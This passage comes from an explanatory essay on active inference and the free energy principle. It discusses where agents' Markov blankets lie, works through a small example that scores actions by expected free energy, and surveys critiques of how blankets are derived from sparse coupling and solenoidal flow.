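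Another reply is that a boundary can depend on a modeller's choices and still be real. A map-maker's choice of scale determines whether a small inlet appears on the map, but the coast is still there. Likewise, after we choose our variables, it is a matter of fact whether the cook's distraction still helps predict smoke once we know that the toast burnt. Some choices are also better than others. A biologist has good reasons to describe a cell by its chemical concentrations instead of the position of every atom.

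This reply shows that conditional independence can be a real feature of the world, but not that it marks the edge of an agent, since the blanket around the smoke is real in the same sense. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston takes a more neutral position than realists or instrumentalists, who regard blankets purely as tools. He treats the claim that a brain behaves "as if" it were making inferences as a mathematical equivalence that people can interpret in several ways.

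A different argument is that an agent needs a boundary in its own model of the world, because otherwise it can't learn what its actions cause. Suppose a woman comes home and thinks there is a one in ten chance that her flatmate is in. Only she or the flatmate could turn on the kitchen light. If the light comes on and she didn't touch the switch, she can be certain the flatmate is in. If she turns it on herself, the probability should stay at one in ten. An agent that updated only on "the light is on" would become certain the flatmate was in every time it flipped the switch itself. Even rats distinguish a noise that signals food from a noise they make themselves by pressing a button.

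To avoid this mistake, the agent has to treat its own action as coming from outside the system it is learning about. This gives blankets an important role in the agent's map, but they are Pearl blankets and may not match any physical edge. Treating actions this way fits Alexei, who really is outside his game, but it is a simplification for an embedded agent like Emmy, whose actions have causes within her world.

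### Brain, body or beyond

Philosophers who use blankets to locate the mind disagree about where its boundary is. Hohwy (2016), in *The self-evidencing brain*, places the boundary inside the body. On this account, the mind begins where receptors deliver sensory signals, including signals from the body's own organs and muscles. It ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain delivers its predictions about movement. The rest of the body is part of the outside world.

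Hohwy (2017), in *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, starts from the idea that the brain works by reducing prediction error, the mismatch between the signals it expects and those it receives. The brain's only evidence about anything beyond the blanket is the blanket's own states. Hohwy accepts that this leads to scepticism, because the brain could not tell if a demon were producing the signals that trees and houses normally produce. But the agent's actions would constrain the demon, which would have to supply the sensations that each action should bring.

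Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, replies that living things have many blankets and that these change over time. One of Clark's examples is an experiment in which Havas and colleagues used Botox to stiffen people's faces and found that they took longer to read emotional sentences. Facial movement seems to help with understanding, but it could be part of the thinking or just another input. Asking whether the face lies inside the mind's blanket only restates that question, because one blanket includes the face and another excludes it.

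Clark and Hohwy also disagree about tools. Clark had previously argued, with David Chalmers, that a notebook can be part of the memory of someone who relies on it. Hohwy objects that, over the long run, the system that keeps prediction error low is most likely the ordinary biological organism. He adds that also counting the person with the notebook as an agent would create two overlapping agents where there seemed to be one. Clark answers that a person's boundaries can move without creating a new person. For example, spectacles help determine what evidence the brain receives while someone wears them, but when they go missing they become another object to look for. Clark therefore identifies an agent with a process that keeps rebuilding its boundaries, even through a change as drastic as a caterpillar becoming a butterfly.

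Clark's view fits the statistics better, since the definition of a blanket gives no reason to put the boundary at the skull. But Clark also holds that our explanatory interests determine which blanket we emphasise. If so, we have to decide which agent we are interested in before a blanket is useful, so we can't use blankets to find agents.

Hohwy offers a definite boundary, but it doesn't strictly meet Pearl's definition. Alcohol reaches the brain through the blood and affects neurons without passing through the sense organs. Someone who knew the state of every sensory and motor nerve could still learn more about the brain from a blood test. Hohwy could add the blood supply to the blanket, but then the mind's boundary would no longer be the sensory surface that the argument about evidence depends on.

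## How does active inference turn beliefs into actions?

An engineer who builds a robot chooses its sensors and motors, and so already knows where its boundary lies. Active inference can then serve as a design for how the robot turns sensor readings into motor commands. The robot chooses an action by predicting what it would sense afterwards and comparing this with what it prefers to sense.

### The agent's model

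Consider an animal that knows there is food on one side of it and something harmful on the other, but has no idea which is which. It can go left, go right, look for a cue or sit still. To handle this as an active inference agent, the animal needs a generative model with four parts:

- Initial beliefs put the food on the left or the right with equal odds.
- Transitions describe what each action changes. The animal can change its own position but not the position of the food.
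- The likelihood gives the probability of each observation in each state. If the food is on the left, going left yields food, going right yields harm, and looking yields a cue that means "left".
- Preferences are a probability distribution over outcomes. The animal gives food 0.6, harm 0.005, nothing 0.195, and each of the two cues 0.1.

A POMDP like the office robot's also has the first three parts, but the fourth replaces its reward function. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) describes preferences as the logarithms of prior probabilities, so for the agent to want an outcome is for it to give that outcome a high probability in advance.

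### Revising beliefs

Suppose for a moment that the animal also smells food on the left, and that such smells come from the correct side nine times in ten. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the food is on the left is now 0.9. Active inference reaches this figure by a different route. It starts with trial beliefs q, which give each state s a probability q(s), and adjusts them to reduce the variational free energy

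F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / P(o, s)],

where P(o, s) is the model's probability for state s and observation o together, and the sum runs over the states. Since P(o, s) = P(s | o) × P(o), we can split this into two terms:

F = −ln P(o) + Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / P(s | o)].

The first term is the surprisal of the observation, which is large when the observation has a low probability under the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trial beliefs are from the exact Bayesian answer. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so F is never less than the surprisal.

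In the example, the model gives a probability of 0.45 to this smell with food on the left and 0.05 to this smell with food on the right. The smell's total probability is therefore 0.5, and its surprisal is 0.69. If the animal keeps its even odds, F is 1.20. Raising the probability of "left" to 0.7 lowers F to 0.85, and raising it to 0.9 lowers F to 0.69, which equals the surprisal. If the animal overshoots to 0.99, F rises back to 0.76.

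With only two states, using Bayes' theorem directly would be easier. But exact updating requires a sum over every possible state, and de Vries (2026) points out in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* that this sum has 10^80 terms for a model with 80 unknown quantities that each have ten possible values. An agent can instead search among simple candidates for q, such as bell curves, and keep the one with the lowest F, though its beliefs will then usually be only approximately right.

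We can also write free energy as complexity minus accuracy:

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / P(s)] − Σ q(s) ln P(o | s).

Complexity is how far the agent's new beliefs are from its earlier ones, and accuracy is how well the new beliefs predict what it sensed. A change in beliefs is therefore worthwhile only if it increases accuracy by more than it increases complexity.

The animal cannot bring F below 0.69 by changing its beliefs, because 0.69 is the surprisal of the smell. To reduce the surprisal itself, it has to act so that it senses something different.

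### Scoring an action

The animal can't compute the free energy of an observation it hasn't made yet. It can predict how likely each observation would be after an action, and what it would learn from each. Active inference combines these predictions into the expected free energy of the action,

G = −Σ Q(o) ln P*(o) − Σ Q(o) D(o).

Here Q(o) is the predicted probability of outcome o and P*(o) is its preferred probability. D(o) is the divergence between the agent's beliefs after seeing o and its beliefs before. The first term is large when the agent expects outcomes it doesn't want, and the second subtracts the expected information gain, so a lower score is better.

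Without the smell, the animal's options have these scores:

| Action | Cost of expected outcomes | Expected information gain | Score G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to one side | 2.90 | 0.69 | 2.21 |
| Look for a cue | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| Sit still | 1.63 | 0 | 1.63 |

Going to one side brings food or harm with equal odds, so its penalty is the average of −ln 0.6 and −ln 0.005, or 2.90. Looking always brings a cue, with a penalty of −ln 0.1, or 2.30. Both actions reveal where the food is, and turning even odds into certainty lowers their totals by ln 2, or 0.69. Sitting still has a penalty of −ln 0.195, or 1.63, and the animal learns nothing from it. Looking has the lowest total, at 1.61, but without the information term the animal would sit still.

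Many active inference agents choose at random, giving each option a probability proportional to e^−G, so the option with the lowest score G is the most likely but isn't always chosen. The animal would then look about 33 per cent of the time, sit 32 per cent, and go left or right without looking the rest of the time. A designer can make the choice less random by multiplying the scores by a constant greater than 1.

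The information term matters so much here because the animal plans only one step ahead. Wilson and colleagues use a similar test, in which a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze can visit a cue before choosing between cheese and a shock. They restrict the agent to one-step plans so that it can't foresee that the cue will be useful. They find that the agent still goes to the cue, because the cue provides one bit of information.

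If our animal can plan two steps ahead and let its second move depend on the cue, it doesn't need the information term to choose looking. Looking and then going to the food scores 2.30 + 0.51 = 2.81, while sitting still twice scores 3.27, and lower is better. But many active inference agents compare fixed lists of actions, such as "look, then go left". Before the animal looks, that list has an even chance of ending in harm, so it scores 2.30 + 2.90 = 5.20, and the animal would again choose to sit still. In such agents, the information term partly makes up for planning that ignores what the agent will know later.

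### Preferences as beliefs

Active inference treats preferences as probabilities, an idea that comes from reversing the usual question about planning. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) explains that the agent supposes its goals have been achieved, then chooses a plan by inferring which of its own actions would most probably have led there.

In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads a research group on the alignment of complex systems, gives the example of reaching for a cup of tea. A person predicts that they will soon be holding the cup. They aren't holding it yet, so the prediction is wrong, and they can correct the error either by giving up the prediction or by picking up the cup. In active inference, the brain works out which muscle positions are most likely given that the hand ends up holding the cup, and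 the muscles then move to match.

For this to work, some predictions have to stay fixed even when the evidence contradicts them. In Kulveit's example, a freezing animal that learned to expect a low body temperature would have no reason to warm up, so evolution has fixed the expectation of a normal one. Other goals can develop from these fixed priors. Someone who has learned that they usually wear a sweater when it is 10 degrees outside will predict that they'll be wearing one, and this prediction leads them to pick it up on the way out.

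Filan objects that when a belief doesn't match the world, we should change the belief, but when a desire doesn't match, we try to change the world. He also imagines someone who predicts that they will see a cup and has a picture of a cup beside them. Looking at the picture shouldn't satisfy them.

Mixing beliefs and preferences would also lead to wishful thinking. Our animal's preferences make food 120 times as probable as harm. If it used those numbers to predict what happens when it goes left, it would go left expecting a meal. Millidge and colleagues therefore suggest keeping two models, an unbiased one for predicting and a biased copy that describes what the agent wants. Similarly, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues separate a "forecast" distribution from a "target" distribution, and say that preferences are not part of the generative model.

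This repair is sensible, but it gives up some of the original idea. Beliefs and preferences are both probability distributions, and the same mathematics is used to compare them, but the agent updates its beliefs when the evidence changes and keeps its preferences.

### The dark room

One objection to active inference is that an agent acting to reduce surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would ever happen. Most animals don't live like this, so, according to the objection, they can't be minimising surprise.

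The usual reply is that surprisal depends on the model. An animal's preferences make a day without food very improbable, so an empty room has high surprisal even if the animal can predict exactly what it will find there. In our example, sitting still corresponds to staying in the dark room. Its outcome is certain, but has a surprisal of 1.63 because the animal gave "nothing" a probability of only 0.195. Kulveit agrees that the preferences are essential, and says that without them an active inference system would explore a little and then mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable.

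The reply succeeds, but it depends entirely on the preferences. If we raise the preferred probability of "nothing" from 0.195 to 0.21 and lower that of food by the same amount, sitting still scores 1.56 and beats looking. So we can't predict whether an animal will leave the room just from the idea that animals minimise surprise. We also need to know its preferences, and if our only evidence for those is that it left, we haven't explained why it did.

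A related objection is that an agent could last without observing its environment and learning about it, although supporters of active inference often argue that any lasting agent must do both. If a species of bacteria lived somewhere extremely uniform, evolution might eventually remove all its machinery for sensing the outside world, while the bacteria went on repairing themselves and reproducing. Supporters answer that real environments vary and only some conditions are survivable, so an organism has to steer towards those conditions using information that may already be out of date. This is true of most habitats, but it means that the need to learn comes from a changing environment and not from survival alone.

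### Utility and reward

In economics, a rational agent maximises expected utility, the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If we define the utility of an outcome as ln P*(o), the first term of G is minus the expected utility. We can convert any finite list of utilities into preferences by taking their exponentials and rescaling them to sum to one. Wilson and colleagues conclude that active inference includes expected utility maximisation and adds a principled account of exploration.

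The two agree when every option is equally informative, but can otherwise conflict. Suppose our animal can have food for certain, or open a box that contains food with probability 0.75 and is otherwise empty. Certain food scores 0.51. The box has a worse expected outcome, 0.79, but the information gain of 0.56 from opening it lowers its score to 0.23. The animal therefore gives up a certain meal to find out what is in the box, even if it will never use the knowledge. Wilson and colleagues write that the agent reduces uncertainty when this should improve its future performance, but the score doesn't depend on whether it will. They suggest counting only information about observations that the agent has preferences over. The animal would then stop studying irrelevant details, but it would still open the box.

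Doubling all the utilities doesn't change what an expected-utility maximiser chooses, but in active inference it makes the preferences twice as strong relative to the information term. When we double the utilities in the original example and rescale, sitting has the lower score (2.40, against 3.04 for looking), so the animal stops looking.

The information term in active inference sends the animal to the cue because the cue is informative. Randomness comes from a separate step that turns scores into probabilities. Some sceptics overlook this difference when they dismiss active inference as a rather poor way to make an agent explore by adding randomness to its actions. But they have a point about exploration, since the formula fixes the value of information regardless of what the information is for.

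Reinforcement learning, the most common way to train an agent to pursue goals, uses numerical rewards. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning optimises a function of states, whereas an uncertain agent should optimise a function of its beliefs about states. They also treat punishments differently from rewards. Their agent rules out moves that lead to punished states, then works backwards from its goals to find the shortest permitted path.

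Their criticism applies to simple reinforcement learning, but not to reward maximisation in general. The office robot maximises reward, yet it chooses its actions from a belief state and can look around first if this will help it reach its goal. De Vries accepts that reinforcement learning can handle uncertainty and exploration, and argues only that engineers often have to add these separately. In POMDP planning, information is valuable because of the rewards it makes possible, while active inference also gives it a value independent of those rewards.

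De Vries adds that writing a reward function that produces the right behaviour in every situation is very hard, and that active inference avoids a separate reward-design stage by placing preferences inside the model. But someone still has to choose the preferences or decide how the agent will learn them, and a bad choice can be just as dangerous as a badly chosen reward. If the designer of our animal sets harm at 0.05 instead of 0.005, and "nothing" at 0.15, going to one side scores 1.06, and the animal runs off without looking.

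### What justifies the score?

Supporters have often presented expected free energy as ordinary free energy extended into the future. They argue that because an agent must minimise free energy, the only consistent belief it can hold about its own plans is that they will minimise it too. Millidge and colleagues accept this reasoning for the sake of argument and ask what the free energy of a future observation would be.

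They take the original formula, apply it to a future time and average over the observations the agent expects. They call the result the free energy of the future. Like ordinary free energy, it is an upper limit on surprisal, in this case the average surprisal of future outcomes under the agent's preferences. But it doesn't reward learning. Expected free energy turns out to be the same quantity with the expected information gain subtracted:

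expected free energy = free energy of the future − expected information gain.

The complexity term is probably the reason. Ordinary free energy penalizes changes of belief, so extending it into the future gives the agent no reason to seek out observations that would change its mind. Millidge and colleagues go further and say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. In our example it neither encourages nor discourages it, because the animal's beliefs are exact and its preferences concern only outcomes, so the penalty for changing its mind cancels out. This leaves 2.90 for going, 2.30 for looking and 1.63 for sitting, so the animal sits still.

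Subtracting the information gain also makes expected free energy a lower limit on average surprisal instead of an upper one. Looking has the lowest expected free energy, 1.61, but its outcomes have an average surprisal of 2.30. For sitting, both numbers are 1.63. So an agent that minimises expected free energy can choose the more surprising option, which is a problem if the whole justification was that agents must avoid surprise.

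Millidge and colleagues offer an alternative to expected free energy, though they don't object to its use. Their alternative, the free energy of the expected future, measures how far the agent's predicted future is from the one it wants. It also rewards information and gives the same scores in our example. One advantage is that it reduces to ordinary free energy once the observation arrives, so the agent can use one quantity for both perceiving and planning. However, it also favours states in which observations are hard to predict, and it assumes that an agent should match its future to a desired distribution, which a believer in expected utility would reject.

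Later work has narrowed the question but not settled it. Champion and colleagues compare two definitions of expected free energy. Both include ambiguity, meaning how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. The first adds the divergence between predicted and preferred observations. It is equivalent to the formula used above, but they find that nobody has yet justified it rigorously. The second instead adds the divergence between predicted and preferred states. It follows from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states, but it is only an upper bound on the first and doesn't yield the version with an explicit information term.

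An agent's preferences over states can conflict with its preferences over observations. Suppose a sensor reports which of two states the world is in and is right 60 per cent of the time. The agent wants to see the first report 80 per cent of the time, but even if the world were always in the first state, the sensor would give that report only 60 per cent of the time. Solving for the matching preferences over states gives probabilities of 2 and −1, which are impossible. An agent that uses only one kind of preference avoids this problem and can still plan coherently.

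De Vries derives the second definition from standard variational inference by adding two "epistemic priors" to the model. One favours plans that keep many future states possible, and the other favours states that produce informative observations. De Vries concludes that planning needs no new principle. But the derivation depends on the exact form of these priors, so the score favours information because the priors already include that preference. This is a good way to build a curious agent, but it doesn't show that every agent that minimises free energy must be curious.

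Kulveit defends active inference by arguing that it is unfinished. He compares it to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists were unsure which formulations were equivalent, and says its untidiness is not strong evidence that it is wrong. This is a reasonable defence of the research programme as a whole, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to use the planning score as a law about living things, because the choice of formula changes what the theory predicts.

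### The engineering case

De Vries argues that active inference suits robots, which face deadlines, faulty sensors and limited power. He says human toddlers would probably beat the humanoid robots that won the 2025 RoboCup football final. A typical robot uses separate programs for perception, planning, movement and learning. De Vries proposes a single process that does all four by reducing free energy.

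His method, reactive message passing, breaks a large model into small pieces that each depend on a few variables. Each piece sends its neighbours a summary of what it implies about the variables they share. In an example with seven variables of ten values each, finding the probabilities for one variable directly takes about a million operations, while passing messages takes a few hundred. A piece recalculates only when its incoming messages change. A footballing robot that has to shoot can stop computing at any moment and act on its current beliefs. If a camera fails, the rest of the model keeps working.

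Other methods also use message passing and can stop early, so these benefits don't all depend on expected free energy. There is also little evidence for them. De Vries reports no comparisons with other methods and calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated", because most of the claimed advantages have been shown only in small experiments. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) describes a growing number of studies in which active inference agents solve standard reinforcement learning tasks, often about as well as classical algorithms. But the studies it cites date from 2018 to 2021, and reinforcement learning has advanced since then. Matching the older algorithms shows that the design works, but gives engineers little reason to switch to it.

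### What the design takes for granted

Before our animal can score anything, someone has to list what it can do and what it can observe. These lists are its interface with the world, and they stay fixed while it learns and plans. The agent of Friston and colleagues comes closest to starting from nothing, since it builds the structure of its model from observations, but its designers still chose the channel through which those observations arrive.

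The choice of interface can affect what we conclude about an agent. Wilson and colleagues use empowerment to measure how much control their maze agent has. Empowerment depends on how reliably different actions lead to different observations. In their maze, it rises from 1 bit to about 1.58 bits once the agent has seen the cue, which they interpret as an increase in agency. In a standard software version of the same maze, the agent also observes its own position, so every action already leads to a different observation and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. Wilson and colleagues designed their simpler version, with fewer observations, so that the increase would show.

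An agent with a fixed interface is in Alexei's position. A designer could add an "injured" state to the model that limits what the animal can do. But, as with AIXI, the model would leave out damage to the machinery that calculates beliefs and scores, because it describes only the animal's body and surroundings.

Most of these agents also live in discrete time. They observe, update, choose and act, then start again, following tables of probabilities. The physical theory behind the free energy principle begins instead with continuous, noisy motion:

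dz/dt = f(z) + ω,

where z is the state of the agent and its environment together, f gives the average direction of motion, and ω is noise. Everything changes at once, and nothing marks the moment at which the agent makes a decision. Friston and colleagues describe moving to discrete time as replacing such equations with tables of transition probabilities, which makes parts of the mathematics easier.

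Planning is hard to connect to the physical theory. In that theory, as de Vries presents it, internal and active states tend to drift towards more probable configurations. This drift concerns the system's present state and involves no comparison of possible futures. Champion and colleagues report that Friston and collaborators have connected expected free energy to the physics, but only for systems with almost no random fluctuations. In those systems, the ambiguity term is redundant because a state determines what the agent will observe. The result doesn't cover the uncertain conditions in which an agent looking for a cue most needs expected free energy.

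The generative model raises a similar difficulty. Our animal's designer wrote its model down as a set of numbers, and the model can be wrong, for example if there is no food on either side. The physical theory has no designer, only a steady-state distribution of how often each configuration of agent and environment occurs. De Vries distinguishes this distribution from the agent's model. He calls reading the internal states as beliefs about the outside an "interpretive step" that "is not forced by the dynamics themselves", and for an artificial agent it is a design decision.

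The physical theory also has to specify where the agent's sensors and motors are. De Vries lists a Markov blanket, noisy motion and a steady state among the theory's assumptions. An engineer can ensure that a robot and its environment influence each other only through the robot's sensors and motors. For a cell, we have only the equations of motion, so we have to derive the boundary from which variables influence which others.

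## Does the absence of direct coupling create a statistical boundary?

Friston's argument from short-range forces assumes that if the inside and outside of an agent influence each other only through a set of boundary variables, those variables form a Markov blanket. But the premise is about equations of motion and the conclusion is about probabilities, so the argument needs a step that connects them.

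The conclusion can fail badly, as the heater example shows. The heater is the inside, the weather is the outside, and the room's temperature is the boundary, since the weather affects the heater only through the room. Once the room has settled, its temperature is the same whatever the weather, so we can't learn anything about conditions outdoors from it. But the heater's output still tracks the outdoor temperature exactly.

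### Two kinds of motion

To find out when the conclusion holds, we need to relate a system's motion to its steady state. Let z stand for all the variables together, with dz/dt = f(z) + noise, and let U(z) = −ln p(z) be the surprisal of a state in the steady state. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, split the average motion f into two parts. If the noise has the same strength everywhere and the circulation follows a fixed pattern, the split is

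f(z) = −Γ∇U(z) + Q∇U(z).

Here ∇U points in the direction of the fastest rise in surprisal, and Γ measures the strength of the noise. The first part, the dissipative flow, pulls the system towards more probable states and so offsets the spreading that noise causes. The second part, the solenoidal flow, runs along lines of equal probability because the matrix Q is antisymmetric (swapping the two variables of an entry changes its sign).

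When marbles in a bowl are shaken constantly, they roll towards the bottom and the shaking throws them back up, so they settle into a steady spread of heights. Adding a swirling motion that doesn't change their height leaves this spread the same, so we can't tell from a photograph whether the marbles are swirling.

In a linear system, f(z) is a matrix J multiplied by z, and ∇U is another matrix H multiplied by z. The split then becomes

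J = (Q − Γ)H.

J describes direct influence. If its entry for two variables x and y is zero, changing y has no immediate effect on how x is moving. H describes statistical dependence, and a zero entry for x and y means that the two are conditionally independent given all the other variables.

Without solenoidal flow, and with independent noise of strength one on every variable, J is simply −H. The zeros coincide, and missing influence does give a blanket. Solenoidal flow breaks this match. Let η be one variable outside, b one on the boundary and μ one inside, the letters usual in this literature. Then

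J_ημ = −H_ημ + Q_ηb H_bμ + Q_ημ H_μμ.

The left side can be zero because all three terms on the right are zero, or because they cancel.

### Three variables in a row

Take a one-way chain in which the outside drives the boundary and the boundary drives the inside:

dη/dt = −η + noise

db/dt = η − b + noise

dμ/dt = b − μ + noise.

The noise is independent, with Γ equal to the identity matrix. We can think of η as a quantity in the world, b as a sensor and μ as a memory. The variances and covariances in the steady state, collected in a matrix Σ, are the unique solution of the continuous Lyapunov equation, which *Structural Identifiability of Graphical Continuous Lyapunov Models* (2025) uses to study systems of this type:

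JΣ + ΣJᵀ = −2Γ.

At the stationary covariance, the pull of the motion balances the spread from the noise. For the chain, the variances of η, b and μ are 1, 1.5 and 1.875. The covariance is 0.5 between η and b, 0.875 between b and μ, and 0.25 between η and μ. The correlation between outside (η) and inside (μ) is therefore 0.25/√1.875, or about 0.18.

If b were a steady-state blanket, this correlation would disappear once we knew b. b accounts for 0.5 × 0.875 / 1.5, or about 0.292, of the covariance. Subtracting this from 0.25 leaves −0.042, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.04. Knowing the sensor's present state therefore removes most, but not all, of the dependence between world and memory.

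The sign is negative because the memory lags behind the sensor. If the sensor reads 1 and the world is at a high value, the world is pushing the sensor up, so the sensor was probably lower a moment ago. The memory is therefore probably lower too.

We can also see the cancellation in the matrices. For this chain, Q_ηb = −1/2 and Q_ημ = −1/4, while H_ημ, H_bμ and H_μμ are 4/109, −48/109 and 80/109. The three terms in J_ημ are therefore −4/109, 24/109 and −20/109, which add up to zero even though H_ημ is not zero.

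Now make the influence symmetric. Each variable decays at rate 2, and neighbours push each other with strength 1:

dη/dt = −2η + b + noise

db/dt = η − 2b + μ + noise

dμ/dt = b − 2μ + noise.

Q is zero here, so the blanket is exact. The outside and inside states have a correlation of 0.33, which falls to zero once we know b.

A blanket can also exist when the inside acts directly on the outside. If we add a swirl between η and b to the symmetric system, with Q_ηb = 1, the steady state stays the same, so η and μ are still independent given b. But the first equation becomes dη/dt = −3η + 3b − μ + noise, where the −μ term is the inside's direct effect on the outside.

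### The argument over solenoidal flow

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) pointed out that Friston's 2013 paper defined a Markov blanket by the absence of direct influences, while later work defined it by conditional independence in the steady state. Its linear counterexamples, like the ones above, show that neither condition implies the other.

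The counterexamples are typical. *Conditional Independence in Stationary Diffusions* (Boege, Drton and colleagues, 2024) proves exactly which independences a pattern of missing influences guarantees in the steady state, assuming independent noise on each variable. In the theorem, two variables are linked if they have a common ancestor, meaning a variable that influences both, directly or through others. A variable counts as its own ancestor. If any chain of links joins the inside to the outside, even one that runs through the boundary, the pattern does not guarantee that the two are independent given the boundary. An agent that senses its surroundings always has such a chain, because the surroundings are an ancestor of its internal states.

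In Pearl's networks without loops, by contrast, we can identify a blanket from the arrows alone. The theorem still allows particular systems to have blankets, as the symmetric one does. But in a linear system, a blanket between two variables requires the strengths of the influences to satisfy an exact equation. Unless the pattern of influences guarantees this, strengths picked at random will almost never satisfy it.

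In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied to a preprint of the critique by Biehl and colleagues. They agreed that it is "generally true" that neither condition, the missing influences or the blanket, implies the other, and that early accounts of the principle had left a requirement unstated. On their account, the principle applies only to systems that have both. To find a form of motion that satisfies both conditions, they ruled out solenoidal flow between two halves of the system, one made up of external and sensory states and the other of internal and active states. Solenoidal flow can remain within each half. For example, an eardrum can oscillate with the air outside, and pacemakers in the nervous system can drive breathing.

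Biehl and colleagues had already found a problem with a stricter version of this rule, which also bans solenoidal flow between internal and active states and between external and sensory states. Without solenoidal flow between two groups of variables, direct influence between them has to run both ways or not at all. Internal states do not directly influence sensory states, so sensory states cannot directly influence internal states either. The system becomes a chain from external to sensory to active to internal states. Sensory states can then affect internal states only through active states, which makes it doubtful that "sensory" and "active" are the right names.

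Friston and his co-authors replied that such a chain may suit a simple cell, whose surface lies over the protein filaments that move it. Their general form also avoids the problem, because solenoidal flow between internal and active states lets sensory states influence internal states directly. But it still excludes our one-way chain, because if b is a sensory state, Q_bμ must be zero, and it is −5/8. This is a large exclusion, since a world that drives a sensor that drives a memory is about the simplest case of perception.

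The reply also changes the original argument. If the principle applies only where a blanket exists, counterexamples can't refute it, but we can no longer derive the blanket from the missing influences. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) explicitly describes the principle as a modelling method that starts with a stipulated definition of a thing and applies to whatever fits it. This is a legitimate way to build a theory, but someone who wants to find agents in a physical description still has to check which systems fit the definition.

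### How common are suitable systems?

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues studied weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest in which an agent and its environment can affect each other in a loop. They found that the requirements hold only in a very narrow range of parameters. Influence from the inside can travel through the boundary to the outside and back, creating dependences between variables that are not directly coupled. They compare this to the brain, where two regions can be active together without any nerve fibres running between them.

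The systems that do qualify lack the asymmetries we expect between perception and action. If we change the symmetric example only so that the outside no longer responds to the boundary, just as the weather does not respond to a thermometer, the correlation between outside and inside is about 0.057. Conditioning on the boundary state b changes it to −0.065, so the dependence reverses sign but does not weaken. Most organisms have a similarly asymmetric relationship with their surroundings. The sun, for example, affects a plant far more than the plant affects the sun.

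In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept the results as accurate but deny that they undermine the principle, although their comment is mainly about the later step from having a boundary to having beliefs. Friston responded that linear systems are poor models of living things. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) then tested two nonlinear systems and report in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* that neither had a blanket in general.

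The first test used two copies of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations that behaves chaotically, with one variable in each copy linked to the other copy. Friston and others had earlier reported a Markov blanket in this pair after approximating its steady state by a bell curve. Aguilera and colleagues ran ten million simulations without that approximation and found that the other variables in the two copies remained statistically dependent, even given the linking variables. They add that the earlier work never claimed a blanket for the true system.

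The second test used a network of six units, small enough to calculate the probabilities exactly. Each unit takes the value +1 or −1, and the units update one at a time in response to their neighbours. The blanket was perfect when the influences between units were symmetric but failed when they were asymmetric, and the failure tended to be larger in networks further from equilibrium. At equilibrium, every change happens as often as its reverse, so a film of the system would look the same played backwards.

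A short argument explains why equilibrium helps. At equilibrium, the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−βE), where E is its energy and β depends on the temperature. If inside and outside do not interact directly, and the variables interact in pairs, the energy is a sum of two terms:

E = E_inside(μ, b) + E_outside(b, η).

The exponential of a sum is a product, so for a fixed b the probability splits into one factor for the inside and one for the outside. Away from equilibrium, the energy-like function describing the steady state need not be a sum of one term for the inside and one for the outside.

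This is awkward for a theory of living things, because a cell stays alive by taking in energy and giving off heat, which keeps it away from equilibrium. A cell that has reached equilibrium with its surroundings is dead. The guarantee is therefore strongest at equilibrium, where such a theory needs it least. Six variables are very few, though, and Aguilera and colleagues leave open the possibility that larger systems behave better. But *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) used one much larger simulation and found that the flow of chemicals across the edges of the spots does not screen their insides from their outsides.

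### Blankets in large systems

Heins and Da Costa worked out what a blanket requires when the steady state is a bell curve. In the linear case, suppose the inside has no direct influence on an outside variable η. Then η and an inside variable μ are conditionally independent exactly when

Σ Q_ηt H_tμ = 0,

where the sum runs over every variable t other than η. In the one-way chain, this sum is (24 − 20)/109 = 4/109, so the condition fails. Under the rule that Friston, Da Costa and Parr proposed, only the terms in which t is another external state or a sensory state remain. If there is no solenoidal flow between the groups at all, a blanket follows automatically.

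Friston and his collaborators had by then proposed the sparse coupling conjecture: in any sufficiently large, nonlinear system with a steady state, two variables are conditionally independent if at least one of them does not directly influence the other. Heins and Da Costa make this plausible for systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours. If most entries of Q and H are zero, the nonzero entries of one will rarely line up with those of the other, so the sum above will usually be zero. They note that how common such systems are depends on what we assume about how Q and H are distributed in nature.

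The assumption that most entries of H are zero is questionable. Each zero means that two variables are conditionally independent, so the assumption presupposes that most pairs of variables are already screened from each other. Short-range forces make J sparse, but H need not be sparse as well, since the one-way chain shows that J can have zeros where H has none.

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, claims to prove a version of the conjecture. He calls the sum above the blanket index. A strict blanket requires every such index to be zero, and a weak blanket requires them to be small. He assumes that each product Q_ηt H_tμ is an independent random number with an average of zero and a size of at most h. In a system of n variables, the largest possible index is then h(n − 1). Sakthivadivel divides the index by this maximum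 and shows that the probability of the result exceeding ε in size is less than

2e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

For 1,001 variables and ε = 0.1, the bound for a single pair is about 1.3 per cent. It shrinks very quickly as n grows, so Sakthivadivel concludes that almost every large system of this kind has a weak blanket.

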